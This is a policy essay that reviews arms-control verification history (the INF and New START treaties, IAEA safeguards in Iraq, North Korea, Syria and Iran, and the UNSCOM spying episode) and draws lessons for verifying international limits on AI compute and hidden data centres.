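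American agencies noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The Obama administration raised it with Moscow in 2013 and announced a violation in July 2014, but did not describe the missile or cite evidence, presumably to protect its sources. The United States did not publish the missile's name until late 2017, and Director of National Intelligence Dan Coats did not explain the tests until November 2018, after Russia had deployed several battalions.

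Russia had more information than the public did because the United States had given it the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. Moscow first denied that the missile existed, then said that it existed but had flown less than 480 kilometres. The INF commission met in 2016 and 2017 without result.

Inspectors might not have helped. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés, but American and NATO officials stayed away, partly because a stationary canister does not show how far a missile flies. The evidence was in the test flights, which only intelligence services had recorded. Inspectors at a data centre could likewise miss a forbidden run if they found only permitted chips and the operator had deleted the run's records.

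The secrecy was a problem mainly because others had to take the American finding on trust. Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* (2018) reported that Coats was going to Brussels to make the case to allied officials, a month after Trump had announced that the United States would leave. By June 2019, NATO's defence ministers were calling on Russia to comply. But governments without access to such briefings could only weigh an American accusation against a Russian denial.

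### Detecting a violation in time

The United States insisted that the INF Treaty be "effectively verifiable". Paul Nitze, a senior adviser to Reagan, told senators in 1988 that verification is effective if it detects any militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. This standard does not require perfect detection, since a few hidden missiles would not change the balance between countries with thousands of warheads.

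The physicists Richard Garwin and Roald Sagdeev used a simpler test that does not mention significance or time. They considered compliance verified when one can reliably detect noncompliance. American intelligence did reasonably well on the 9M729 by that test, while by Nitze's the warning was early enough but the response failed. Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms-control agency, had foreseen this problem in a 1961 essay, *After Detection—What?*, which argued that a violator worries less about being noticed than about what the other government will do next.

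Some critics thought Nitze's standard excused too much. Defense Secretary James Mattis told the Senate in 2017 that the 9M729 gave Russia no "significant military advantage", but warned that tolerating it could erode all arms control. His warning seems right, because a violation can matter for what it reveals about the violator even if the weapon changes little.

Nitze's standard is very demanding when applied to AI. Russia took roughly a decade to develop and deploy its missile, but 10,000 H100s could complete a training run at the proposed cap in about three days. An agency that found the site a week after training began would detect the violation only after the run had finished. Nitze's standard is therefore a good argument for banning undeclared clusters themselves, as the MIRI drafts do.

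### The end of New START

Inspections under New START ended long before the treaty lost its legal force. The United States and Russia stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, Russia barred inspectors from its sites, complaining that Western sanctions and airspace restrictions kept its own inspectors from travelling. In the podcast episode *New New START or New Finish?*, Lewis and Stein (2022) asked how anyone could carry out inspections during the war in Ukraine. Russia then postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission and, in February 2023, suspended its participation, but said it would respect the numerical limits.

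New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and six months later there was no dialogue (Kommersant, 2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). According to an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). This statement of intent contains nothing that could be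 verified.

The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos and submarines by satellite, and their 1988 agreement to announce missile launches in advance did not lapse with New START. But the treaty's inspections and data exchanges have ended, as has its promise not to interfere with the other side's monitoring. Satellites can't replace the warhead counts that the treaty provided, so each side's estimate of the other's deployed warheads will probably get worse every year. National monitoring survived the end of the treaty, which an international inspectorate might not have done, but it works less well without the other side's help.

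### Withdrawal, matching and bargaining

A government that caught the other side cheating could withdraw from the treaty, build the same weapon or withhold something the violator wanted. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty because of the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the Soviet Union gave in. It responded to Russia's 9M729 missile with diplomacy, sanctions and research on a similar missile, then left the INF Treaty in August 2019, which ended the legal problem but left Russia with its missiles.

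Matching a violation is tolerable in nuclear arms control because one more missile on each side roughly restores the balance. If MIRI is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, matching a secret attempt to build one would add to the danger. The remaining responses are bargaining and force. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply with an AI agreement if they cannot shut down each other's chips. The Krasnoyarsk case gives this some support, but the violator in that case badly wanted future agreements.

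The treaties required little trust between the two countries, and they helped create some. Both countries also gave up sovereignty equally, with American inspectors outside a Soviet factory and Soviet inspectors outside an American one. That symmetry probably did as much as the technology to make inspection tolerable, and the United States and China could copy it.

### From missiles to chips

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly 4,100 land-based and submarine launchers between them. The world now has about 5,000 frontier AI chips for each of those launchers. But chips are concentrated in data centres, and there are probably fewer large data centres today than there were silos in 1972. The treaties are therefore quite a good precedent for verifying limits at large data centres, but a much weaker one for small sites.

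A silo also has only one purpose, so finding an undeclared one more or less proves a violation, whereas an undeclared data centre might be serving a bank. Governments owned nearly everything that the nuclear treaties limited. The privately owned Magna plant was an exception, and it required months of work. Companies own most large AI data centres and keep their customers' secrets in them, so an AI agreement would have to repeat the Magna negotiations hundreds of times.

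The other difference is the number of countries involved. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how even that treaty needed the consent of third countries for inspections on their soil. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States had to extend the arrangements to the Soviet successor states, six of which had sites to inspect. The treaty's two-party design also became a reason to abandon it. When Trump announced the US withdrawal in 2018, he complained about Russia's violation and about China, which had never signed and was building the missiles the other two had given up. A US–China agreement on AI would face the same complaint as soon as a third country could train a comparable model.

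## The International Atomic Energy Agency: central inspectors who use states' intelligence

Unlike the American and Russian treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has its own international inspectors and a board that can find a state in breach by majority vote. But it has no spies or reconnaissance satellites, and it has rarely found a hidden nuclear site unless someone else told it where to look.

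The IAEA also doesn't police the strongest states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the agency's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection. The five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian facilities they volunteer. A central authority for AI would have to inspect the United States and China, which the IAEA has never had to do beyond such facilities.

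### From declaration to Security Council

Safeguards begin when a state declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. The state then reports every significant change. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) put the volume of reporting at about 700,000 accounting entries a year.

The accounting works like a stock check. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280. It should have 520 left. If inspectors find only 518, someone has to work out whether the other two are stuck in the pipes, the result of measurement error or stolen. The agency compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In a plant that handles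 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 percent measurement error is 80 kilograms, or roughly enough for ten bombs. AI chips should be easier to account for because they can be counted individually.

During inspections, IAEA staff count and weigh items, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, seals and cameras preserve what the agency calls "continuity of knowledge". A seal shows if someone has opened a container, but doesn't stop them from opening it.

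Inspectors report problems to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-nation Board of Governors. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the Board can then formally find the state in non-compliance, call on it to correct the problem, and report it to the UN Security Council. No state has a veto on the Board. Of the two bodies, only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

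### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, and during the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it in order. In other buildings at the same complex, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

The inspectors missed this because they only checked what Iraq had declared. The agency had the right to request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had never done so to look for a secret programme, and it had little information to justify a request. Foreign intelligence services had missed much of the programme too. It was discovered only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to let inspectors in, as the Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* pointed out.

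That year the agency set up a unit to analyse open sources, and told the Board that it would also use information governments had collected through "national means". The larger reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it reports much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site, and can take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

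The protocol makes lying harder, because a false declaration has to agree with many more facts that the agency can check. Inspectors still can't search a country freely, and they need a reason to ask about a particular place. States can also decline the protocol. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* counted 132 non-nuclear members of the NPT that had ratified the protocol by September 2021. Iran applied it provisionally from 2016 until February 2021.

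### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The following month, the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. Inspectors wiped equipment at the Yongbyon nuclear centre with cloth, and laboratories analysed the particles. The results suggested several rounds of separation over several years, but North Korea had admitted to only one. The waste from the separation could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had.

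American satellite photographs showed two nearby sites that looked like waste stores. Workers had apparently covered one of them with earth and trees. North Korea said both were military sites with no connection to its nuclear work. In February 1993, Director General Hans Blix requested a special inspection. The Board looked at the American photographs in a closed meeting, where governments that had trouble judging an isotope ratio could see that someone had tried to hide a building.

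North Korea objected that the agency was acting on an enemy's intelligence, refused the inspection, and announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. North Korea then suspended its withdrawal but still kept inspectors out of the two sites. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The photographs persuaded the Board partly because the agency's own samples had already raised the question. An AI inspectorate would often lack such independent support. Laboratories can date plutonium dust years later, but chips keep no comparable trace of a finished training run.

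### Syria after 2007

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States had evidence that the building was a nearly finished reactor, including photographs from inside it, but did not give this evidence to the agency until April 2008. By then Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building on the site. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, criticised both the bombing and the delay in telling the agency.

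Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles. Syria refused to let them visit three other places that might have been connected. The agency could have requested a special inspection but never did, although the Carnegie Endowment's *IAEA Must Reassert its Authority to Save the Nonproliferation Regime* (2009) urged it to start using that right again. In May 2011, the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

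There was probably another reason for the silence before the raid, besides protecting sources. If Israel had told the agency, inspectors would have asked Syria for access, and Syria would have learned before the attack that its reactor had been discovered. A state considering sabotage or an airstrike has a strong reason not to tell inspectors what it knows. Both MIRI drafts for AI allow such attacks, so members that discovered a hidden data centre would have the same reason to stay silent.

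### Iran from 2002

In August 2002, an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Many people suspect an intelligence service helped the group, though this is unproven. The agency's inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003 and later found traces of highly enriched uranium there. Iran said the traces had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad, and the agency found that this explained most of them.

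From 2005, the United States gave the agency documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on explosives and a missile warhead. More than ten countries contributed information. Iran called the documents forgeries, and the agency could not show Iran all of them because the governments that supplied them objected. In 2011, the agency judged the information "overall, credible". The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) notes that the agency issued its final assessment of the alleged work in December 2015.

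Israeli agents then stole part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. Israel passed information from the archive to the agency, which helped inspectors decide where to take their own samples. They found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. Murphy (2026) recounts in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because it had failed to explain such traces.

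### Testing intelligence before using it

A government that supplies intelligence may be mistaken or may want to get a rival into trouble. According to the 2014 IAEA document, information from third parties makes up a very small part of what the agency uses, and some of it has turned out not to be credible.

Staff first examine the source and check that the claim is technically plausible, for example that a reported uranium conversion experiment makes chemical sense. They then compare the claim with the state's declarations, inspection results, trade data and satellite images, which the agency bought from about 20 commercial suppliers in 2014. The agency has a separate evaluation group for each state, so the people judging the claim should already know the country's nuclear industry. If the matter still seems relevant, the agency raises it with the state and may follow up with a letter, an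 inspection or a visit under the Additional Protocol. This usually settles the question.

The agency keeps such information on a separate computer system and shows it only to staff who need it. This protects the source but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the agency tests the information. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) sets out the complaint that specialists had changed the safeguards system over a decade without properly explaining the changes to member states. The 2014 document, which followed six technical meetings with member states, was partly a response to such complaints.

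States also disagree about what should count as evidence. Carnegie Endowment (2011) described misgivings about a report on North Korea that used an account by Siegfried Hecker, an American scientist who had visited Yongbyon. Some people in Vienna considered the account close to hearsay because no government had officially supplied it and the agency had not verified it. Meanwhile, Arab governments had asked for information about Israel's nuclear weapons, but the agency's staff would not use unofficial claims about them. An AI agency that accepted leaks about one great power's laboratories but ignored leaks about the other's would quickly lose its reputation for fairness.

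### The disclosure dilemma

A government that discovers a violation may face what political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call the disclosure dilemma. Publishing the evidence may destroy its source by exposing an agent or a satellite's abilities, while keeping quiet lets the violator continue. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) argues that an international body can offer a way out if it can keep secrets. It receives the intelligence privately, checks it, and acts on it without revealing where it came from. In this respect, a secretive organisation may enforce rules better than a transparent one.

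To test this, they collected new data on intelligence that states had given the IAEA and examined known cases of nuclear proliferation. As the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a short review of their later book, says they also drew on interviews.

The agency's history fits the argument, but the causes are hard to separate. The agency improved its handling of secrets after the shock of Iraq, at about the same time as the Cold War ended and inspectors gained new powers. Any of these changes could have encouraged states to share intelligence or discouraged secret programmes. Researchers also can't count the intelligence that governments still withhold, and a fall in the number of suspected facilities could be partly due to states getting better at hiding them.

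Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that states with good intelligence gain influence over the agency by choosing what to tell it. A government may also stay silent for reasons that better security wouldn't change. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a treaty, because other members learn that cheating is common and feel less safe.

For AI, this favours the ISIA over the coalition draft, whose technical body could not keep secrets from the US or Chinese governments. But the ISIA would benefit only if intelligence services trusted its staff, who would come from rival countries, to keep secrets. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) concludes that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence services and verifiers, but that effective verification depends on it.

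### Iran since the strikes of 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the Board's finding of June 2025, and the United States soon joined in. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. Iran accused the agency of providing a justification for them. Reuters' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with IAEA* (2025) reports that, under a law that took effect on 2 July, Iran's Supreme National Security Council must approve any inspection. Inspectors left Iran on 4 July.

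Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that autumn but not to the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June, a 14-point memorandum set out principles for ending the war, and agency chief Rafael Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). But in mid-November, Grossi reported that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the Bushehr power station (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026)).

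Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. The agency should normally check such material every month but hasn't been able to for a year and a half. It also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told it about just before the strikes. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

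Iran also says that the agency can't be trusted with secrets. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026)). In July 2025, an Iranian member of parliament had claimed that inspectors carried spy chips in their shoes. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to ensure that nobody misuses the information it holds. On 29 November, Eslami ruled out inspections of the attacked sites until the agency condemns the strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

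These accusations are self-serving, and Iran has not publicly proved them. But the worry behind them doesn't depend on a leak, because the agency routinely tells member states, including the United States and Israel, how much uranium a country has and which plants it runs. Iran had declared the plants that its enemies bombed. A government asked to declare its data centres under an AI treaty might reasonably wonder whether it was drawing up a list of targets, particularly if the treaty allowed other members to attack data centres.

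### Four trips to the Security Council

VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance. The Board's referrals of North Korea, Syria and Iran produced very different responses:

| Referral | Board vote (for, against, abstaining) | Security Council's response |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28–2–4 | Asked it to reconsider leaving the NPT |
| Iran, February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Demanded a halt to enrichment, then imposed sanctions |
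| Syria, June 2011 | 17–6–11 | Took no action |
| Iran, September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Heard Grossi appeal for access in October, with Russia and China opposed to action |

The quality of the evidence doesn't explain these differences. Russia and China voted to refer Iran to the Security Council in 2006 but voted against it in 2026, when they said the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Eight days after the Board's vote, they vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members supported it (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)).

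The Board also took 15 months to refer Iran after its finding against it. In that time, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete about 15 training runs at the proposed AI cap. The ISIA's council could call for sanctions itself, which would avoid the veto and some of the delay, but its members would still have to carry out the sanctions.

### Taiwan

Taiwan ratified the NPT but lost its place in the IAEA after the UN transferred China's seat to Beijing in 1971. The agency kept inspecting Taiwan under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. It refers to the island as "Taiwan, China" and treats its contacts there as non-governmental, and Beijing tolerates this. Taiwan still cannot join as an ordinary member state, but it also accepts the measures in the Additional Protocol.

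The United States has had more influence than this legal arrangement suggests, because it supplied nuclear fuel and technology to Taiwan and was its main protector. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was a CIA informant. In January 1988, he fled to the United States with information about secret work towards a bomb, and the US government made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. International inspectors were in Taiwan throughout, but ending the project required Chang's information and American pressure.

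An agreement on AI chips could easily copy the diplomatic wording, but the leverage would be harder to reproduce because Taiwan now makes the product that everyone else needs. Taiwanese chipmakers would also want to protect their manufacturing secrets. Inspectors might avoid much of the risk to those secrets by counting finished chips at the factory gate, as the Americans did with missiles at Votkinsk.

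### Applying the agency's methods to AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) covers possible AI equivalents of 24 tools the agency uses to evaluate states. Krawec considers how technically difficult each tool would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start, but takes no position on whether an "IAEA for AI" should exist.

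The most feasible of the three tools it discusses in detail is a public database modelled on the agency's Open Source Information System. The agency's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for the countries they follow. Researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or company.

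Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible because AI developers already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks. They could add summaries of the compute they used, though a company breaking the rules could omit anything it chose. Krawec gives compulsory hardware inventories, the closest match to nuclear accounting, a low rating because no international body has the power to demand them. These inventories would do the most to verify a limit on chips, but they would require a treaty.

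Krawec thinks the IAEA's system works because it compares information from different sources. The study recommends that AI verifiers combine open sources, voluntary disclosures, and independent measurements or inspections. That list omits intelligence that one state supplies about another, which the IAEA does use. The omission may not matter much for declared data centres, but verifiers looking for undeclared ones would lack the kind of evidence that led the agency to the suspected waste stores in North Korea and, too late, to the reactor in Syria.

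## The United Nations inspectors in Iraq: intelligence services inside an international body

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, Security Council resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with any missile that could fly more than 150 kilometres. The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to do the rest. UNSCOM probably had the strongest powers of any modern inspectorate. It also relied on national intelligence services for much of its information, and one of those services used the commission to spy on Iraq.

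### Powers over a defeated country

UNSCOM's *United Nations Special Commission* lists the inspectors' rights to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, enter any site above or below ground, copy any record, remove samples and install monitoring equipment. The commission chose the sites itself and could visit any number at the same time. Both MIRI drafts for AI, by contrast, require a council to approve each challenge inspection.

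Iraq agreed to inspections because it had just lost a war and could not freely sell its oil until it complied. It still kept inspectors out at times, and it took two years to accept long-term monitoring. No great power would accept such terms for its data centres, so the case is more useful as a test of what inspectors with very strong powers can achieve than as a model for verifying limits on AI.

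UNSCOM's inspectors achieved a lot. Amorim's *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999), which reports a UN panel's review of their results, credits UNSCOM with supervising or certifying the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and 600 tonnes of chemical agent. UNSCOM also accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. It had watched the destruction of only 48 operational missiles (UNSCOM 1998), so it mostly had to work out what had happened to missiles that no longer existed.

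Hans Blix, who led the IAEA until 1997 and later UNSCOM's successor, has said that Iraq had declared nearly everything UNSCOM destroyed, or at least the sites that held it. In Pomper and Kerr's *Interview with Hans Blix*, he says that UNSCOM "hardly ever stumbled upon something" that Iraq had concealed, and that it found little after 1994.

Iraq's biological weapons programme was the major exception. Israel gave UNSCOM documents showing that Iraq had bought ten tons of growth medium, a nutrient that laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals used about 200 kilograms a year, but the country had imported 39 tons in 1988, nearly two centuries' supply. Faced with this evidence in 1995, Iraq's leading weapons biologist admitted to producing thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin. Verifiers could similarly compare a country's purchases of AI chips with its declared data centres.

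### Borrowed staff and aircraft

UNSCOM was small. It put its total staff at about 120 in 1997, not counting aircrew, and spent $25–30 million a year. Governments gave it people, aircraft and equipment worth about twice that. More than 1,000 people from over 40 countries served on its inspection teams. Many were still employed by their own governments, and the UN paid only their expenses.

From August 1991, the United States flew U-2 reconnaissance planes over Iraq for UNSCOM. American analysts interpreted the photographs, and some inspectors also took them to Israel for analysis, which angered Iraq.

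This help gave UNSCOM abilities that no international body had had before, but UNSCOM did not always control the results. In early 1996, its inspectors began helping to intercept the radio messages of the Iraqis who were hiding weapons. This was a political risk for UNSCOM, but the CIA kept the intelligence. That September, Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who then led UNSCOM, complained to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" and been "denied access to the data", according to Gellman's *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (1999).

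### What the United States did with its access

On 6 January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported the eavesdropping, and American officials soon confirmed part of the story. Lippman and Gellman's *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (1999) describes how inspectors carried commercial radio equipment in 1996 and 1997 to record the coded messages of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces. The inspectors then sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis.

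UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation, which had a legitimate purpose because the units that protected Saddam also hid his weapons. But the same recordings would help anyone who wanted to overthrow him. Lippman and Goshko report in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (1999) that Washington called anything it learned about matters other than the weapons a by-product of the inspections.

*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999) describes a second operation, based on documents and unnamed officials. The United States never publicly confirmed it. In 1996, UNSCOM started sending pictures from its monitoring cameras to Baghdad by radio. The American technicians who built the relay stations reportedly hid antennas in them to intercept the Iraqi army's ordinary communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM had not authorised this and gained nothing from it. One official said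 the United States did not want its access to depend on a multinational body that might not last.

Ekéus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. His successor, Richard Butler, reportedly told associates that if it was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers". The State Department spokesman would neither confirm nor deny the story, although an official had told reporters in January that the United States did not place its own agents on UN teams. The report is detailed and quite persuasive, but the public evidence does not prove it.

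Claims about how Washington used the intelligence are even less well supported. Sources told the Boston Globe that the aim was to track Saddam's movements, but Lynch's *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (1999) says it was unclear whether anyone planned to topple him. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, later alleged that the spying helped target Saddam in air strikes. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone and disputed several of Ritter's statements.

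Iraq said all along that UNSCOM was a cover for espionage. It had an obvious motive to say so, since it hid a biological weapons programme for the first four years of inspections. Gellman concluded that each side had been telling the truth about the other, since Iraq was concealing weapons and the United States was using the inspections to spy.

Nobody at the UN outside UNSCOM was in a good position to investigate. Unnamed advisers said that Secretary-General Kofi Annan had convincing evidence of the spying, but his spokesman replied the same day, "We have only rumours." The statement (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999) adds that UNSCOM could see classified American intelligence but Annan and his staff could not. UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

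UNSCOM left Iraq on 16 December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began bombing the country, and Iraq would not let it return. The disclosures did not end the inspections, but they made UNSCOM's return much harder to negotiate. Arms Control Today wrote in early 1999 that they might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and the Security Council replaced it that December.

### New rules for a new inspectorate

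The successor was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Blix. Its rules drew on the Amorim panel's advice and were partly a response to the spying.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' employer | Often their own governments | The UN |
| Intelligence | Went both ways, with some joint collection | Went only from governments to inspectors |
| Reconnaissance aircraft | American U-2s | American U-2s, with French, German and Russian aircraft planned |

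UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002, after the Security Council gave the country a "final opportunity" to comply. They arrived at sites without notice and, according to Blix, Iraq never refused them access. By mid-February, about 100 inspectors had carried out more than 400 inspections.

Governments gave the inspectors a growing number of tips. The inspectors checked about three dozen sites where British and American intelligence had reported banned weapons, and found none, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*. In all, intelligence led them to three finds, which the IAEA lists as a stash of nuclear documents, some rocket boosters and several empty chemical warheads.

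American officials responded that Blix's team had visited only 10 percent of the suspected sites the CIA had identified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blix's Final Words to Security Council on Iraq Are of Caution* (2003). American teams could search the whole country after the invasion and found no stockpiles either, which weakens this objection.

Blix disagreed with Washington partly over what inspectors could treat as evidence. He has said that in December 2002 he thought Saddam had banned weapons, but that inspectors were not there "to have gut feelings". In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, he said that inspectors could report only evidence they could examine themselves and present publicly. By this standard he questioned US Secretary of State Colin Powell's claim that satellite pictures showed Iraq clearing a munitions depot before an inspection, because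 the two pictures were taken several weeks apart and the movement could have been routine. He also announced in the briefing that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range and was therefore illegal.

He also warned against assuming that missing items were hidden. An Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, which might mean that Iraq still had the agent or that it had kept poor records. Investigators under an AI treaty would face the same question on a larger scale, since they might be unable to account for a million chips. The treaty should state in advance whether a gap in the records is itself a violation or only a reason to inspect.

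### The Niger letters

Several governments gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Niger agreeing to sell uranium to Iraq. The United States and Britain had used the alleged deal as evidence that Saddam was rebuilding his nuclear programme.

The IAEA obtained letters from Niger's government and compared their format, contents and signatures with those of the documents. On 7 March 2003, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic", and outside experts agreed (IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*). One of the forged letters, dated October 2000, bore the signature of a man who had not been Niger's foreign minister in 14 years (CNN, 2003).

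ElBaradei also rejected the suggestion that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Iraqi design papers, purchase records and committee minutes showed a long and rather unsuccessful effort to copy an imported rocket. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, the agency had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

The agency could make these checks without better spies or satellites because it could question both governments, study their papers and send specialists to the factories. It also had no earlier judgement to defend, whereas American and British leaders had already told the public that Iraq was a threat.

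### Why the findings did not stop the war

On the day ElBaradei exposed the forgeries, Blix told the Security Council that verifying Iraq's disarmament would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, and the war began the next day.

The inspectors could show that a specific document was false or a building was empty, but not that Iraq had no weapons anywhere. Blix later compared proving this to proving that there is no tennis ball in a room. The Security Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq, which could not or would not produce convincing records of what it had destroyed. This allowed Washington to treat Iraq's failure to explain itself as grounds for war, regardless of what the inspectors found.

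The IAEA's past mistakes also made its findings easier to dismiss. Two days after ElBaradei's report, US National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice said the agency had missed Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, 1995 and 1998. Blix accepted that the old safeguards had failed before 1991. But the information that emerged in 1995 concerned work Iraq had done in 1990 and 1991, and he had no idea what she meant by 1998.

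By then the United States also had a large army waiting in the region. Blix thought the build-up had helped make Iraq cooperate, but that once it reached 250,000 troops its momentum was hard to stop. The inspectors had no power to delay an invasion. Their doubts probably made it harder for the United States to win the Security Council's approval, but it went to war without that approval.

Both MIRI drafts would similarly let a state attack a suspected AI project before any international body had ruled on the evidence. The argument for acting quickly may be stronger with AI, because a large hidden cluster could finish a forbidden run within days. But checking one suspicious building would usually take much less time than searching all of Iraq. A treaty could require the accuser to wait for a quick inspection before using force, unless the host refused to allow one.

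### Staffing and equipping an AI inspectorate

If governments lent experts to a new AI agency to get it started, the UN's experience in Iraq suggests that the loans should be short. An American official said that the people sent to UNSCOM worked for the UN while they were there, but that "afterwards, of course," their government debriefed them. An engineer who spent six months inspecting Chinese data centres and then returned to an American laboratory would be a serious security problem, even if nobody had planned it.

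Permanent staff have less reason to favour their home countries, though a UN contract cannot guarantee loyalty. But their knowledge of AI would soon go out of date. The Amorim panel recommended supplementing permanent staff with temporary specialists from an approved list. An AI agency could do the same but let only permanent staff handle the most sensitive material, such as model files and the names of informants.

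The agency would also have to control its equipment. The panel advised the UN to set the specifications for monitoring devices and buy them independently, which would make it harder for a government to hide antennas in them. This matters even more for AI, because a device that records a data centre's network traffic might also be able to copy a model worth billions of dollars. Hosts should be allowed to take such devices apart, but if Gellman's report is right, Iraqi technicians repeatedly took apart the inspectors' devices and still missed the antennas.

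### Sharing and handling intelligence

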